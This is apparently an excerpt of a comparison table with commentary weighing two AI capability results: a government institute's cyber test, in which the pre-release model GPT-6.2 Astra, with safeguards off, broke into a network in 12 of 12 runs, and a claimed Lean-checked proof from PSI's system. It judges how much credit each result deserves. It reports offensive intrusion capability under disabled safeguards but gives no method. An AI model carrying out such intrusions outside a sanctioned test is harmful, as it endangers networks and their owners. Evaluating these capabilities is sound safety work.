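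| Result | GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in 12 of 12 runs | PSI's system found a correct proof |
| What ran | A pre-release model with safeguards off, no defenders and extra starting access | An unnamed Anthropic model in PSI's own system |
| Baseline | GPT-5.6 Sol, which never succeeded | None |
| Who ran the test | A government institute with access to the model | The claimant |
| Is the result real? | Yes, under those conditions | Yes, Lean and human experts have checked it |
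| What deserves the credit? | The newer model for most of the improvement, with about 90% confidence | Unknown as between the model and PSI's system |
| Main alternative | The models had different scaffolds or budgets | Either part could have made most of the difference |
| What could change the verdict | A rerun in a second scaffold, with the setup error fixed | The same model in a plain scaffold, or an older model in PSI's system |

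The 90% is a judgement based on the contrast between complete success and complete failure, and on Irregular finding a gain in different tests. It applies only to the improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, not to the model's share of the credit for the break-in. For PSI's proof, any percentage would mostly reflect what the reader believed before seeing the announcement, so "unknown" is more honest than 50%.
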